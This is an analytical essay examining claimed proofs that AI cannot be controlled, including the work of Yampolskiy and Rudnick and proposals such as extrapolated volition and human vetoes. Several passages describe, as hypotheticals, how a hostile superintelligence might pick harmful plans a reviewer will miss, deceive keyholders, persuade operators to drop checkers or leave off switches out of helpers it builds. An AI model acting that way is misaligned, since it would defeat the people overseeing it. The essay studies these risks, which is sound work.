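A related result concerns what people can ask of an AI that they trust. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title. An earlier version of the paper called the first and third properties safety and artificial general intelligence. All three have strict definitions:

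- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate, whether because of a proof, tests or both.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their main example is deciding whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. For any system S, they construct a program G that does the opposite of what S outputs about it, like the program D in the proof about halting. G runs S on G's own text, loops forever if S outputs "well-behaved", and otherwise stops. In the simplest case, S always finishes and never acts at random. If S is accurate, it cannot output "well-behaved", so G stops and is therefore well-behaved.

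Anyone who trusts S can follow this proof and solve the problem, but S can never give the correct answer, so S does not have human-level reasoning.

A second construction covers systems that may run forever or act at random. G receives a program and a possible record of S classifying that program, instead of running S itself. G checks whether the record is valid, which always takes a finite time. If the record is valid and ends in "well-behaved", G runs the program on the same input and puts "Not" in front of its output. Otherwise G outputs 0. If there were a valid record of S classifying G itself as well-behaved, then G, given its own text and that record, would have to output "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible.

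The proofs are correct, but they do not show that people reason better than machines. S could also prove that G stops if S is accurate. As with Löb's theorem, S cannot then assume its own accuracy, but people who trust it can. A second AI that assumed S was accurate would solve the problem just as easily. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to separate humans from all AI systems. They distinguish their result from an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who used Gödel's theorem to argue that human mathematical insight goes beyond any machine's.

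The result does not carry over to the ordinary meanings of the three words. People usually call a reasoner human-level if it does as well as a person across a wide range of problems, not if it solves every problem that any person can solve. A perfectly accurate human expert whom a program could simulate would also fail the strict definition, because she could not solve her own version of G but colleagues who trusted her could.

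Panigrahy and Sharan defend their definition with an analogy to chess. They argue that an AI that could not solve positions most human players find easy would lack some part of human thinking. They also note that many advanced chess programs still misjudge some positions that human experts find easy. Yet these programs beat every human player, so a system can have such gaps and still be far more capable than people overall.

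Ordinary trust is also weaker than the strict kind, because people trust doctors and bridges without assuming they never fail. Panigrahy and Sharan report a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers, so relaxing only the definition of accuracy does not avoid the problem. But they say their result does not rule out combining the three properties under looser definitions that could still be useful in practice.

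An accurate system can answer "don't know" about G without harming anyone. The theorem is more worrying for a system that does meet the strict definition of human-level reasoning. If people assume that such a system is never wrong, they must be mistaken, so they should keep some way of catching its errors.

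## The dilemma among explicit, implicit, aligned and delegated control

People who can correct an AI still have to decide how literally it should take their orders. If it does exactly what they say, it will carry out their mistakes, but if it does what it thinks best, they may no longer be in charge. Yampolskiy bases the central proof of his 2022 paper on this tension. He distinguishes four types of control and argues that none of them can provide both safety and control with complete certainty.

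### Four ways to stop a car

His example is a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the first rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout |

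The argument can be put as follows.

1. Explicit control is incomplete, because no AI can obey the order "Disobey!", and it is unsafe, because people give harmful orders.
2. Delegated control leaves people with no control, and it is unsafe because the AI acts on values that are not theirs.
3. Implicit and aligned control are compromises between explicit and delegated control, and guarantee neither safety nor control.
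4. Therefore no type of control guarantees both.

Yampolskiy thinks the same conclusion applies to other classifications, including one with six levels, from an AI that carries out commands to one that replaces the human commander. Because he demands certainty, even a very small chance of failure makes his conclusion true. The argument is more interesting if it also shows that people could not get a high degree of both.

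### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy models his paradox on the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false". If a car is given the order "Disobey!", understood as an order about itself, the car can obey only by disobeying that same order. It therefore obeys the order if and only if it disobeys it, which is a contradiction.

The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent the car is, or even on its being a machine, so it would work just as well for a human servant or a trained dog. *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, a post on LessWrong, applies the same paradox to artificial general intelligence, which might be no more capable than a human.

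The paradox also depends on the exact wording. Yampolskiy offers "disobey my orders" as a longer version. Suppose "my orders" means all of the passenger's orders, and the passenger has also told the car to turn left. The car can then turn left, obeying that order and disobeying the other, without contradiction.

Yampolskiy says that "Disobey!" differs from an order that nobody can fulfill, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". It does differ, since a machine that draws nothing has clearly failed, whereas failing to obey "Disobey!" would also be a way of obeying it. But nothing the machine could do would count as success in either case. The passenger has not described any outcome the car could bring about, and so has not lost control over any outcome.

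Philosophers have long discussed a similar puzzle about whether an omnipotent God could make a stone too heavy for God to lift. Either answer implies that there is something God cannot do. A common response, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas in the 13th century, is that omnipotence means the power to do anything possible. A stone that an all-powerful being cannot lift is a contradiction, so being unable to make one is not a lack of power. In the same way, complete control over a car could mean that it obeys every order that anything could obey, and the paradox does not rule out this kind of control.

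Safety depends on how the car behaves when it receives a contradictory order. Designers could have it keep driving safely and ask the passenger what they meant. It would not have to recognize every possible contradiction, which no program can do if people can give orders in a rich enough language. It could spend a few seconds looking for a way to carry out the order and ask if it finds none.

The example of the car that stops on the highway is a better objection to explicit control. The order is consistent and the car obeys it, yet someone may die as a result. This shows that literal obedience is dangerous, but not that the passenger lacks control.

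### Acting on what people would want

Yampolskiy's example of delegated control is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which suggests that a superintelligence should begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would act only where these wishes agreed. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but have different tastes in pizza toppings, so the AI would prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of toppings.

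Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Fred's "extrapolated volition" is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, which is box B.

Yampolskiy objects that the proposal would replace humanity. He calls present people H0, and the people they would become after a great deal of extrapolation H10000000. H0 would not accept the values of H10000000, he argues, so the AI would be serving people who do not exist against the wishes of present people, whom it would have to change or replace.

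However, extrapolating somebody's wishes means predicting what they would choose, which does not change them. Fred is the same person after someone works out that he would prefer box B. The AI would replace present people only if their extrapolated selves wanted it to. Yudkowsky intends the opposite, since the calculation starts from the wishes of people now alive, including their wishes to live and to be free. If people would predictably "scream" about a result later, the AI is supposed to change course now. He concedes that he may not be able to make the idea work, and that some of the problems he is trying to solve may be impossible or ill-defined.

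Yampolskiy's objection becomes stronger as the extrapolated person becomes less like the real one, a difference Yudkowsky calls "distance". The distance is short in the diamond example, because Fred would agree as soon as somebody explained the mistake. It is greater if Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but claims to be protecting others. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he would be horrified by the plan if he became the person he hopes to be. At a long distance, Fred would not understand his extrapolated wishes.

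Yudkowsky suggests giving distant selves more power to forbid things than to require them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. The AI might stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes, but should not make them fill their lives with cheesecake. This asymmetry would reduce the risk that Yampolskiy describes. But later in the same essay, Yudkowsky reclassifies these rules as optional additions to the initial design.

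Yampolskiy also considers it likely that extrapolated humanity would adopt a dangerous value such as antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. He gives no evidence for this. He cites a scenario by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger in which a benevolent superintelligence concludes that nobody can suffer from not existing, and acts on that conclusion. But that system follows its own moral reasoning, not a prediction of what people would want.

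A more specific danger appears in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal. Suppose that the extrapolated people bargain over the future, and that if they fail to agree, one of them, chosen at random, decides everything. Suppose also that 1% of them truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. With a good future worth 1 and no future worth 0, the value of failing to agree is, for everyone else,

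0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is worse than no future at all, so the other 99% would rather give the 1% control of everything than risk it. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this observation in a 2023 note, and writes that anyone who could miss the problem, potentially including himself, is not reliably smart enough to carry out the proposal. Designers could choose a different bargaining rule, but the example shows that a method that looks fair could have a terrible result.

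Yampolskiy is right that people would give up control under this proposal. He wants any decision to put AI in charge to have an "undo" button, and he quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the programmers to make a last decision at some point and set the AI irrevocably in motion. But the proposal is about alignment, and its supporters do not recommend starting with it. According to Arbital, it is far too difficult for a first attempt, and the first advanced AI should probably carry out limited tasks instead.

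### Whether a useful adviser needs different values

Yampolskiy has a more general argument against any AI that acts as an ideal adviser.

1. The adviser's values are either the same as ours or different.
2. If they are the same, the adviser is not very useful.
3. If they are different, we are neither safe nor in control.
4. Therefore no ideal adviser is useful while also leaving us safe and in control.

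He still relied on step 2 in a later statement, reported by SciTechDaily, that a useful adviser must have superior values of its own.

Step 2 confuses values with knowledge. Somebody who tells Fred to take box B shares his goal of getting the diamond for himself, and is useful because they know where it is. Arbital gives the example of a person who asks a friend for orange juice without knowing that the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous. The friend only needs to know about the poison to help, not to have better values. In Yampolskiy's own example of aligned control, the car is useful because it knows where the rest stop is.

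He could reply that "values" includes every preference a person has, even Fred's preference for box A. The adviser's values would then differ from Fred's, but the difference would not threaten Fred, so step 3 would be false.

The argument is more convincing when people need to reconsider what they ultimately care about, since knowledge alone may not be enough. An adviser who persuaded slave owners to free their slaves would have needed to care about the slaves, or at least to understand why the owners should. Still, advising people is different from overruling them. Yampolskiy says that a superintelligence with superior values must either force those values on humanity or replace us with people who share them. He leaves out a third option, in which the superintelligence explains its values and lets people reject them. This would protect people only if the superintelligence were honest, because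 it might be able to persuade them of almost anything.

### The two middle types

Yampolskiy discusses implicit and aligned control in only a few sentences. He calls them intermediate points between explicit and delegated control that trade safety against control. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a popular version of the argument published in Daily Philosophy, he concludes that humanity can "either be protected or respected, but not both".

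The options between two bad extremes are not necessarily bad. A car that takes 20 seconds to reach the shoulder when told to stop takes very little control away from the passenger and avoids most of the danger of stopping in traffic. The delay could be harmful if the car is on fire and the passenger needs to get out at once, but a car with common sense would then treat the middle of the highway as the safest place to stop.

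Aligned control has a different weakness, because the car may misjudge why the passenger wants to stop. A passenger who feels faint may not want to wait for a rest stop 10 km away. The car can reduce this risk by asking, "Rest stop in six minutes, or pull over now?" Asking takes little time, though it would be less useful if the passenger could not understand the options.

Safety and control also do not always trade off against each other. Better brakes and sensors let a car stop sooner and more safely, which gives the passenger more of both. Designers face a trade-off only when they can no longer improve one without worsening the other. The explicitly controlled car has the least autonomy of the four and is dangerous for that reason, contrary to Yampolskiy's claim that increased autonomy is "synonymous with decreased safety".

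People's wishes may also be inconsistent but still possible to satisfy. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Whichever topping this person gets, they would have preferred another. But a helper could offer all three at once and see which one the person picks, or let them choose their own topping and only make sure that the pizza is not poisonous.

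Yampolskiy says that people could compromise by sacrificing some capability for some control, and that such a system could be very beneficial and present "only a limited degree of risk". But he also says that there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's survival is at stake, which is hard to reconcile with accepting a limited risk. He has shown that implicit and aligned control are inadequate only if no risk is acceptable, and by that standard every other way of building anything that could threaten humanity is inadequate too.

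### Combining types of control

A system can use different types of control for different decisions. Taxi passengers, for example, let the driver choose the route but can tell the driver to stop at any time, which combines delegation with a veto.

The only mixed arrangement in Yampolskiy's classification is a cyborg that combines a human and an AI. He expects the human brain to become a bottleneck as the AI improves, until the combined system makes decisions without it. This is plausible if the human has to take part in every decision, but less so if the human only has to say "stop". Saying it takes no more thought when the AI becomes faster, although knowing when to say it may become much harder.

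Arbital proposes a veto over extrapolated volition. One person would look at what the AI had worked out and answer 1 for "proceed" or 0 for "stop". If the answer was 0, the programmers would learn nothing else about the result. They might even put that person in a room with explosives that a 0 would set off. The secrecy is meant to keep the programmers from rejecting results until they get one they like. If the ancient Greeks had built such a system, they might have been horrified to see a future without glorious deaths in battle and changed it, but if nobody had looked at the result, a programming error might have turned their world into paperclips.

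A second arrangement on the same page bases the veto on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. The AI would predict whether they would vote for or against the result for humanity as a whole, which they could not edit. If the predicted vote was against it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would disregard everyone else if given the power. If the second result was rejected too, the AI would shut down safely. Because no living person casts the vote, the veto may fail along with everything else if the AI predicts human wishes badly.

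A human veto can make an accident less likely without making it impossible. Suppose one in 1,000 of an AI's proposed plans is harmful, and a reviewer misses one harmful plan in ten. If the two failures are independent, one proposed plan in 10,000 is harmful and gets through. But if the AI chooses harmful plans that the reviewer is likely to miss, the failures are not independent, and the veto may be almost worthless.

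A veto that people can use only before the system starts is also much weaker than one they can use at any time. Even then, the system needs a safe state to return to, because stopping a surgical robot halfway through an operation could kill the patient. Yampolskiy quotes Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people in a campaign against modern technology, warning that people might become so dependent on machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide". To keep a veto useful, people would have to avoid depending on a system they might need to stop.

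### Malicious and mistaken controllers

Yampolskiy's most practical point is that the people in control may be dangerous. He writes that nobody can solve AI safety without first solving "human safety". He then poses another dilemma, in which an AI either obeys malicious humans and is unsafe, or resists them and so also takes away everyone else's freedom to use it as they see fit.

The dilemma treats control as either complete or absent, but it can be partial. A car could stop whenever any passenger told it to, but refuse to drive into a crowd no matter who gave the order. That restriction would keep a murderer from using the car as a weapon, and most people would never want to do what it prevents. The car would sometimes refuse wrongly, for example if it mistook a flock of birds for a crowd.

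People can also want a system to refuse their orders. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be freed. When they ignore his later order, they are following his earlier one. SciTechDaily reports that Yampolskiy sees a paradox in a value-aligned AI that refuses an explicit order. But a refusal is compatible with control if people chose the rule behind it and can change that rule when they are thinking clearly.

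People still have to choose the rules, and they may be malicious or mistaken. One way to limit their power is to divide it. Suppose five people hold keys to a powerful AI and at least three must agree before it acts. If each has a 1% chance of being malicious, and these chances are independent, the chance that three or more are malicious is about 1 in 100,000. If all five had to agree, the chance that all of them are malicious would be 1 in 10 billion, but a single malicious keyholder could block everything useful, and the chance of having at least one is 4.9%. These figures would offer little assurance if one government had appointed all five, or if the AI could deceive three of them at once.

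Dividing power also does not help when everybody makes the same mistake. The Greeks, for example, might all have agreed that a glorious death in battle was good. This is a reason to let people revise the rules later. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the rules could still change after the programmers' last decision, but any change would depend on the AI's calculation of what people want.

### Rudnick's argument from definitions

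Rudnick's *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (2019) gives a shorter argument that control is impossible, without using the four types. It argues that there is no possible world in which humans control a superintelligence, because the definitions rule it out. The argument has ten steps, which reduce to four.

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
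2. Anyone who solves the control problem can limit what a superintelligence can do.
3. Anyone who can limit what a superintelligence can do is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. If a human solved the control problem, that human would therefore be at least as intelligent as a superintelligence, which contradicts step 1.

The argument is valid, and whether it succeeds depends on step 3. Rudnick knows that this step is not true of intelligent beings in general. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* is less intelligent than the ants it infects, yet it controls them, making them climb to a high leaf and bite down before growing out of their bodies. Rudnick replies that step 3 is only about superintelligence, and suggests that it may be impossible for anything less intelligent to impose limits on a being above some threshold of intelligence.

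This keeps the example from refuting the premise but gives no reason to believe the premise. Rudnick admits that the reason superintelligence would be different is unknown. A claim about every possible world needs more support than the possibility that a threshold exists. A circuit breaker, which has no intelligence, could also limit how much power a superintelligence draws.

Rudnick's main support for step 3 is a comparison with the chess program AlphaZero. A human cannot beat it in a fair game, but might win with days to think about each move or with help from a stronger computer. Rudnick calls these advantages cheating. But he also says that in the real world the only rules nobody can break are the laws of physics. By that standard, designers are not cheating if they spend years preparing before switching a system on, or if they use other computers to check it.

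He considers two objections to step 3. One is that people could give an AI a goal while it is no more intelligent than they are, and it could keep that goal as it improves itself. The other is that a superintelligence might consent to a limit. For example, if people created one by running a copy of a human brain on very fast hardware, they could ask it not to harm anyone, and it might agree.

Rudnick replies that these would be "insignificant" control. A significant limit must result from human intervention, which excludes limits such as the speed of light, and it must last as long as the system does. A system with a good goal obeys it only while it wants to, and might lose it if a cosmic ray flips a bit in its memory. A system that consents to a limit can withdraw its consent. He therefore restricts steps 2 and 3 to significant limits.

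The revised argument still does not reach a contradiction. A goal might last for a system's whole existence even though nobody could be sure in advance that it would. Such a goal would meet Rudnick's definition of a significant limit, and people less intelligent than the system would have imposed it. To exclude this case, Rudnick has to require a guarantee that the limit will last. But he also says that a "super-superintelligence" could control an ordinary superintelligence, and a cosmic ray could disable the controls it imposed too. If significant control requires a guarantee against every such accident, greater intelligence is not enough to achieve such control.

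Rudnick and Yampolskiy do not count it as control when a system does what people want because it shares their goals. They can define the word that way, but doing so does not make such a system dangerous. A superintelligence that freely kept a promise never to harm anyone would be outside human control in Rudnick's sense, but people would be safe from it for as long as it kept the promise.

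## The objection that the arguments prove too much

Critics have objected that several of the uncontrollability arguments prove too much, meaning that the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. By Rudnick's standard of significant control, employers do not control their employees either, even though most shops can trust a cashier with the till. An employee follows instructions only while willing to, and nobody can guarantee that the willingness will last.

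A famous example of the objection dates from the 11th century. Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist, because the greatest conceivable being would be less great if it existed only in the mind. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists. Anselm then had to explain why his reasoning worked for God but not for islands. Gaunilo's reply does not identify Anselm's mistake, however, and God might exist even if the argument fails.

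Applied to control, the objection goes as follows.

1. The premises of an uncontrollability argument are true of some familiar thing, such as a phone or an employee.
2. People control that thing well enough for their purposes.
3. Therefore the premises can be true of something that people control well enough.
4. Therefore the premises alone do not show that a superintelligence is beyond that kind of control.

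A defender of the argument can deny step 1 by pointing to a relevant difference, or deny step 2 by claiming that people do not really control the familiar thing.

### From a one-line program to a corporation

The simplest case is CSER's program that only prints "I am not dangerous". Assumption 2 excludes this program from the containment argument because it cannot simulate other programs. Yampolskiy has no such restriction when he applies Rice's theorem. He calls safety "the most non-trivial property possible" and concludes that people obviously cannot test candidate AIs for it automatically. But Rice's theorem does not recognize degrees of non-triviality. Printing "I am not dangerous" on every input is also a non-trivial property, so no program can decide for every program whether it has this property, but anyone can see that CSER's program does.

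A verified operating system is a harder case. Its core, the kernel, controls what every other program on the computer may do. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the seL4 kernel, about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. They later proved that programs running on it cannot change memory without permission. A computer with this kernel can run any program that fits in its memory, so it is as close to a universal machine as a physical device can be. No checker could determine what every such program will do, but the proof covers all of them because it is about what the kernel allows.

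This proof assumes that the hardware works, and it does not show that a program with permission to send emails will send only harmless ones. Löb's theorem also applies to the software that checked the proof, but engineers rely on that software anyway.

Alfonseca and colleagues themselves introduce the comparison with people when they support Assumption 2 by quoting Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil, an eraser and strict discipline is "in effect a universal machine". CSER replies that hardly anyone would call people unpredictable in principle for that reason. Suppose a clerk agrees to work through the steps of a Turing machine by hand, and to burn the company's accounts if it halts. No checker can determine, for every machine, whether the clerk will burn the accounts. But managers don't need such a checker, because they don't give clerks these instructions and they keep copies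 of the accounts.

Other arguments also apply to the clerk. A clerk who has been honest for ten years might be waiting for a large enough sum to steal, so no probation period can prove honesty. Nobody can fully explain why the clerk made a particular decision, since that would mean describing a brain. The clerk also cannot obey the order "Disobey!"

Strict definitions of control have the same problem. No employer has complete control over an employee by Haider's standard, because everyone sometimes does something unforeseen. Yampolskiy writes that complete control over an intelligence would include setting its IQ to a chosen range, such as 70–80 or 160–170, and removing its ability to drive or remember faces. Employers cannot do these things to their employees and do not need to.

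Corporations are a closer comparison because they can do far more than any one person. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists what she sees as holes in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence. She writes that large and powerful systems already seek power and have goals that are "clearly not aligned with human goals", but that people and other organized groups still keep the resulting problems under control, "for some definition of 'under control'".

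Grace criticizes an argument about what is likely, which can survive a few exceptions. Exceptions do more damage to an argument that control is impossible in principle. Yampolskiy writes that people are neither safe nor in control as long as a superintelligence's values differ from theirs, but corporations show that a difference in values is not enough by itself to deprive people of safety and control. He also quotes a writer who expects a powerful AI to exploit any gap between its values and ours, just as powerful corporations "often act legally but immorally". The quotation fairly describes people's imperfect control over corporations. However, legislators can close a loophole after a corporation has used it, which might be too late with a superintelligence.

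The table shows which of the arguments' main premises are also true of these four cases.

| Premise | One-line program | Computer running seL4 | Employee | Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker is right about every program, including this one's rivals | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a program could simulate people | Yes, on the same condition |
| It can carry out any program, given enough memory | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
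| Tests cover only a tiny part of what it might face | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can fully understand all its decisions | No | Yes, for some programs | Yes | Yes |
| It has far more possible states than its controller has responses | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The order "Disobey!" creates a paradox for it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It relies on a logic that cannot prove its own reliability | No | Yes, through the proof checker | No | No |
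| It is more intelligent than every person | No | No | No | Disputed |
| It is hostile and far more capable than everyone who opposes it | No | No | No | No |

### Phones without guarantees

Alfonseca and colleagues raise a version of the objection in their own paper, noting that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. Nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain reaction that transmits missile launch codes and starts a nuclear war. Yet people use their phones every day, confident "for all practical purposes" that they are not in one of the troublesome cases.

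Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this "practical safety" may not extend to a superintelligence, because machine learning lets programs adapt and makes their eventual behavior harder to foresee. This may be true, but it is a matter of degree, since smartphones already contain a great deal of AI, as they note in their introduction.

They also concede that computability theory cannot settle whether the practical safety of phones would carry over to a superintelligence. Their theorem applies to phone programs as much as to any others, so it gives no reason to trust phones but fear a superintelligence. People can trust phones because apps have limited permissions, phones have no connection to missile controls, and billions of people have used them for years without their phones starting a war. A superintelligence would have no comparable record, and its developers might give it far wider permissions.

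### Whether people are under control

Yampolskiy accepts much of the comparison with people and treats it as further evidence for his conclusion. He writes that AI is very likely uncontrollable and that a "reduction to the human control problem" can show this. In Daily Philosophy, he calls people "fundamentally unsafe" because they crash their cars all the time, and argues that an AI with human values would be as unsafe as a typical person.

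Yampolskiy does not give a mathematical reduction like the one in the containment proof. To do so, he would have to show that controlling people is impossible, not just that nobody has fully managed it, and that a method for controlling AI would also control people. For example, a method that kept an AI from launching missiles would not stop anyone from crashing a car.

Calling people uncontrollable also makes the conclusion less alarming. If a superintelligence were uncontrollable only in the way that bus drivers are, people could live with it much as they live with bus drivers. The conclusion is alarming only if a superintelligence would be uncontrollable in some further way, which the comparison with people does not show.

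Yampolskiy's concern about people is stronger when it is about what they would do with more power. AI Impacts summarizes an argument that people who broadly agree about what is good today might, with much more power, choose futures that most others would consider catastrophic, and that AI may give some of them that power. One counterargument on the same page is that this applies to anything that empowers people, so it fails to show that AI is unusually dangerous among desirable technologies. The argument does apply to other technologies, but they differ in how much power they give and how many people receive it. AI could still be unusually dangerous if it gave a small group far more power than electricity or printing ever did.

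Yampolskiy tries to distinguish superintelligence from ordinary software. He writes that narrow AI, which performs only one kind of task, can be made safe because it has a finite number of choices, so in theory people can counteract every bad one, whereas a general intelligence has infinitely many. But whether the number of possibilities is finite does not determine how hard a system is to control. A program that adds whole numbers of any length has infinitely many possible inputs, yet people can prove that it always adds correctly. A chess program can face only a finite number of positions, but far too many for anyone to check one by one. The distinction also puts human employees in the same category as general AI, because their choices are just as open-ended.

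Some of the results in Yampolskiy's survey do not mention intelligence. He quotes the physicist David Wolpert, who proved that no device can control itself and that no two distinguishable devices can control each other. The second result applies to two laptops as much as to a person and a superintelligence, and it rules out only mutual control, not control in one direction. Yampolskiy's own "Fundamental Thesis of Security" is that every security system eventually fails. That applies to bank vaults too, and banks deal with it by using alarms, limiting the cash they hold and buying insurance.

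### What might set a superintelligence apart

A bank can survive a robbery, but humanity might not survive a mistake with a superintelligence. Yampolskiy and Hunt emphasize this difference in *Nautilus*, where they call the stakes "so incredibly high". Higher stakes mean that control needs to be more reliable, but they don't change how reliable people can make it. The halting theorem applies equally to the software in a nuclear power plant and the software in a toaster, although the power plant needs much stricter safety checks.

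A superintelligent AI may also differ from a corporation in how fast it gains power. Yampolskiy and Hunt expect an AI that can improve itself to become much smarter than people very quickly. A corporation usually takes years to become powerful, which gives governments time to notice and respond. If a superintelligence needed only days, governments might not have that time. But speed alone does not make control impossible. Trading programs act faster than any human, and stock exchanges handle this by automatically halting trading when prices fall too far. This works partly because the programs do not try to disable the halt.

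A system that tried to defeat its controls would be a much worse problem. CSER says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, so engineers almost never need to worry about it. This is reassuring about phones, but a hostile superintelligence could make that effort, looking for the rare cases in which a checker fails and causing them on purpose. Human programmers already do this when they write malicious software, and users protect themselves partly by limiting what any program may do. A superintelligence might find flaws in those limits that no human attacker would.

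Much of the control over employees and corporations also comes from other people. A dishonest clerk faces colleagues, auditors and courts, all with roughly human abilities. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Rudnick cites, argues that people could not punish an AI for breaking a contract, because nobody could imprison or kill an AI that stored copies of itself in many places. This matters only if an AI would keep its promises because it feared punishment, but it does show that a contract with an AI would provide less security than one with a person.

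Governments may be a better comparison than corporations. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any corporation. It argues that we should expect the largest risks to come from the most powerful organizations, just as we should expect them to come from the most powerful AI systems. This comparison is less comforting than Grace's, because several governments in the 20th century killed millions of their own citizens and nobody inside the country was strong enough to stop them. But even those governments depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. A superintelligence that ran its own factories would not have that weakness. Several superintelligences of similar ability might restrain one another, or they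 might cooperate against people.

These are serious reasons to think that a superintelligence would be harder to control than a corporation. They are also claims about how such systems would behave, and none comes from computability theory. Adding them to the argument from the halting problem gives the following.

1. No checker is right about every program.
2. A superintelligence would be hostile, and far faster and more capable than anyone opposing it.
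3. Its first serious success against people would be irreversible.
4. Therefore people would lose control of it permanently.

This argument is barely weaker without its first premise, because a sufficiently capable hostile system might persuade its operators not to use even a perfect checker. Without the second and third premises, the argument shows only what is already true of phones. The empirical premises therefore provide almost all the support for the conclusion, so deciding whether to believe it mostly requires evidence about speed, hostility and capability.

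### Arguments from a capability gap

The objection is much weaker against arguments that depend on a superintelligence being far more capable than people. Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability is one such argument. It defines a superintelligence as smarter than any person, so it does not apply to employees. A version of the proof limited to a single skill does apply to them. The manager of a chess club cannot predict the moves of a grandmaster who works there, but still decides when she plays and how much she earns. The manager keeps control because the grandmaster's advantage is limited to chess.

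The objection also applies to broader claims about intelligence. Rudnick cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who says that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", and the historian George Dyson, who proposes that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand. Both claims would apply to an ordinary office worker. Dyson infers that people could only have faith in such a system, but employers have better grounds than faith for relying on their staff, such as references and audits.

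Rudnick avoids this problem by restricting his main premise to superintelligence, so the fungus that controls ants does not refute it. But if ants, employees and corporations are too different from a superintelligence to count against the premise, they also give it little support.

The objection is weaker against Aguirre's argument from conflict, which concerns a system that is hostile and more capable than the people trying to restrain it. Nobody can point to an employee or a corporation that fits this description and remains under control. Cases with smaller gaps in capability provide some evidence about what to expect. Prisoners sometimes outwit their guards, more often when the prisoners are clever and the guards are careless, but most don't escape, because the guards control the building. How much this advantage would help against a much more capable prisoner depends on the size of the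 gap and the quality of the prison, so it can't be settled by a theorem about programs in general.

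## Perfect guarantees and sufficient control

Most of the claimed proofs rule out only a perfect guarantee of control. They leave open whether people could have sufficient control, just as a prison can be good enough without being escape-proof. The usual reply is that nothing less than a guarantee is sufficient when one failure could end humanity.

### How strongly the arguments define control

After collecting dozens of published definitions, Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". This definition does not mention certainty, which he requires only later, in his proof about the four types of control. The proof therefore answers the original question only if safe control requires certainty.

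He sets such a high standard partly because he thinks society is unlikely to tolerate mistakes from a machine, even if it makes fewer than people do. This is a prediction about public opinion, and people still fly although automatic systems have contributed to crashes. His stronger reason is that extinction is irreversible. Yet he also says that the best people can hope for is "a probabilistically safe system", and that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts.

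Haider's standard of full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements is even stricter. Haider gives five reasons why nobody can meet it.

| Constraint | Basis | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | The order "Disobey this order" | Obedience to every order |
| Indeterminacy | Nobody can write down all of morality as rules | A complete moral code fixed in advance |
| Incorrigibility | A shutdown may conflict with the AI's goals | Certainty that it will accept a shutdown |
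| Unverifiability | Löb's theorem | A system's general proof of its own soundness |
| Incomputability | The halting problem | A checker that is right about every program |

Haider illustrates indeterminacy with a self-driving car that must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and perhaps injure its passengers. Moral theories disagree about what it should do, so no set of rules will satisfy everyone. But people who disagree about the car can agree that an AI must not kill everybody, and they can try to prevent that without settling their disagreement.

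The argument from incorrigibility uses work by Soares and colleagues on "utility indifference", or designing an AI to have no preference about whether people shut it down. Such an AI has no reason to resist a shutdown, but it also has no reason to spend anything on keeping the off switch working. If it builds a helper program and giving it an off switch would cost one cent, it leaves the switch out. This is a serious weakness in one design, but it does not show that every design has a similar one, or how often the weakness would lead to disaster.

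Haider concludes that people should give up on complete control and reduce the risk to a manageable level, which amounts to recommending sufficient control. Haider suggests using formal verification where it helps, monitoring AI systems while they run, and having people review the systems' decisions. Haider also accepts the view of Alfonseca and colleagues that a small error rate above zero is the best available. Those errors need not be dangerous, because a sound checker errs only by blocking safe programs.

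### Risk targets in engineering

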